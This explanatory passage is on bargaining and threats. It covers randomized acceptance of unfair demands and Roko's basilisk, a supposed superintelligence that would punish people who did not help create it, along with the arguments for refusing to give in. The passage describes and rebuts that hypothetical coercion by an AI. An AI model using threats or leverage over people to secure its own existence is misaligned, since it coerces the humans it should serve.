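Randomization can also limit the damage from refusing unfair demands. Suppose one side demands 60% of a resource and the other thinks an even split is fair. If the second side accepts with a probability just under five-sixths, the first gets slightly less than 50% on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than half. Conflict then follows about one time in six, whereas a firm refusal would lead to conflict every time.

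The best-known imagined threat by an AI is Roko's basilisk. In 2010 Roko, a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggested that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped build it, because fear of the punishment would bring it into existence sooner. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the forum, rejected the argument but removed the post and banned the topic for five years. The usual answer is to refuse to give in. Punishing people after the AI exists can't change what they did before, so the AI benefits from the threat only if people give in beforehand, and it gains nothing by threatening those who predictably won't. Yudkowsky also argued that such blackmail would require people to know far more about the future AI than they do. A person today can't predict whether an AI that nobody has built would carry out the threat, so its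 eventual policy gives her no reason to obey.
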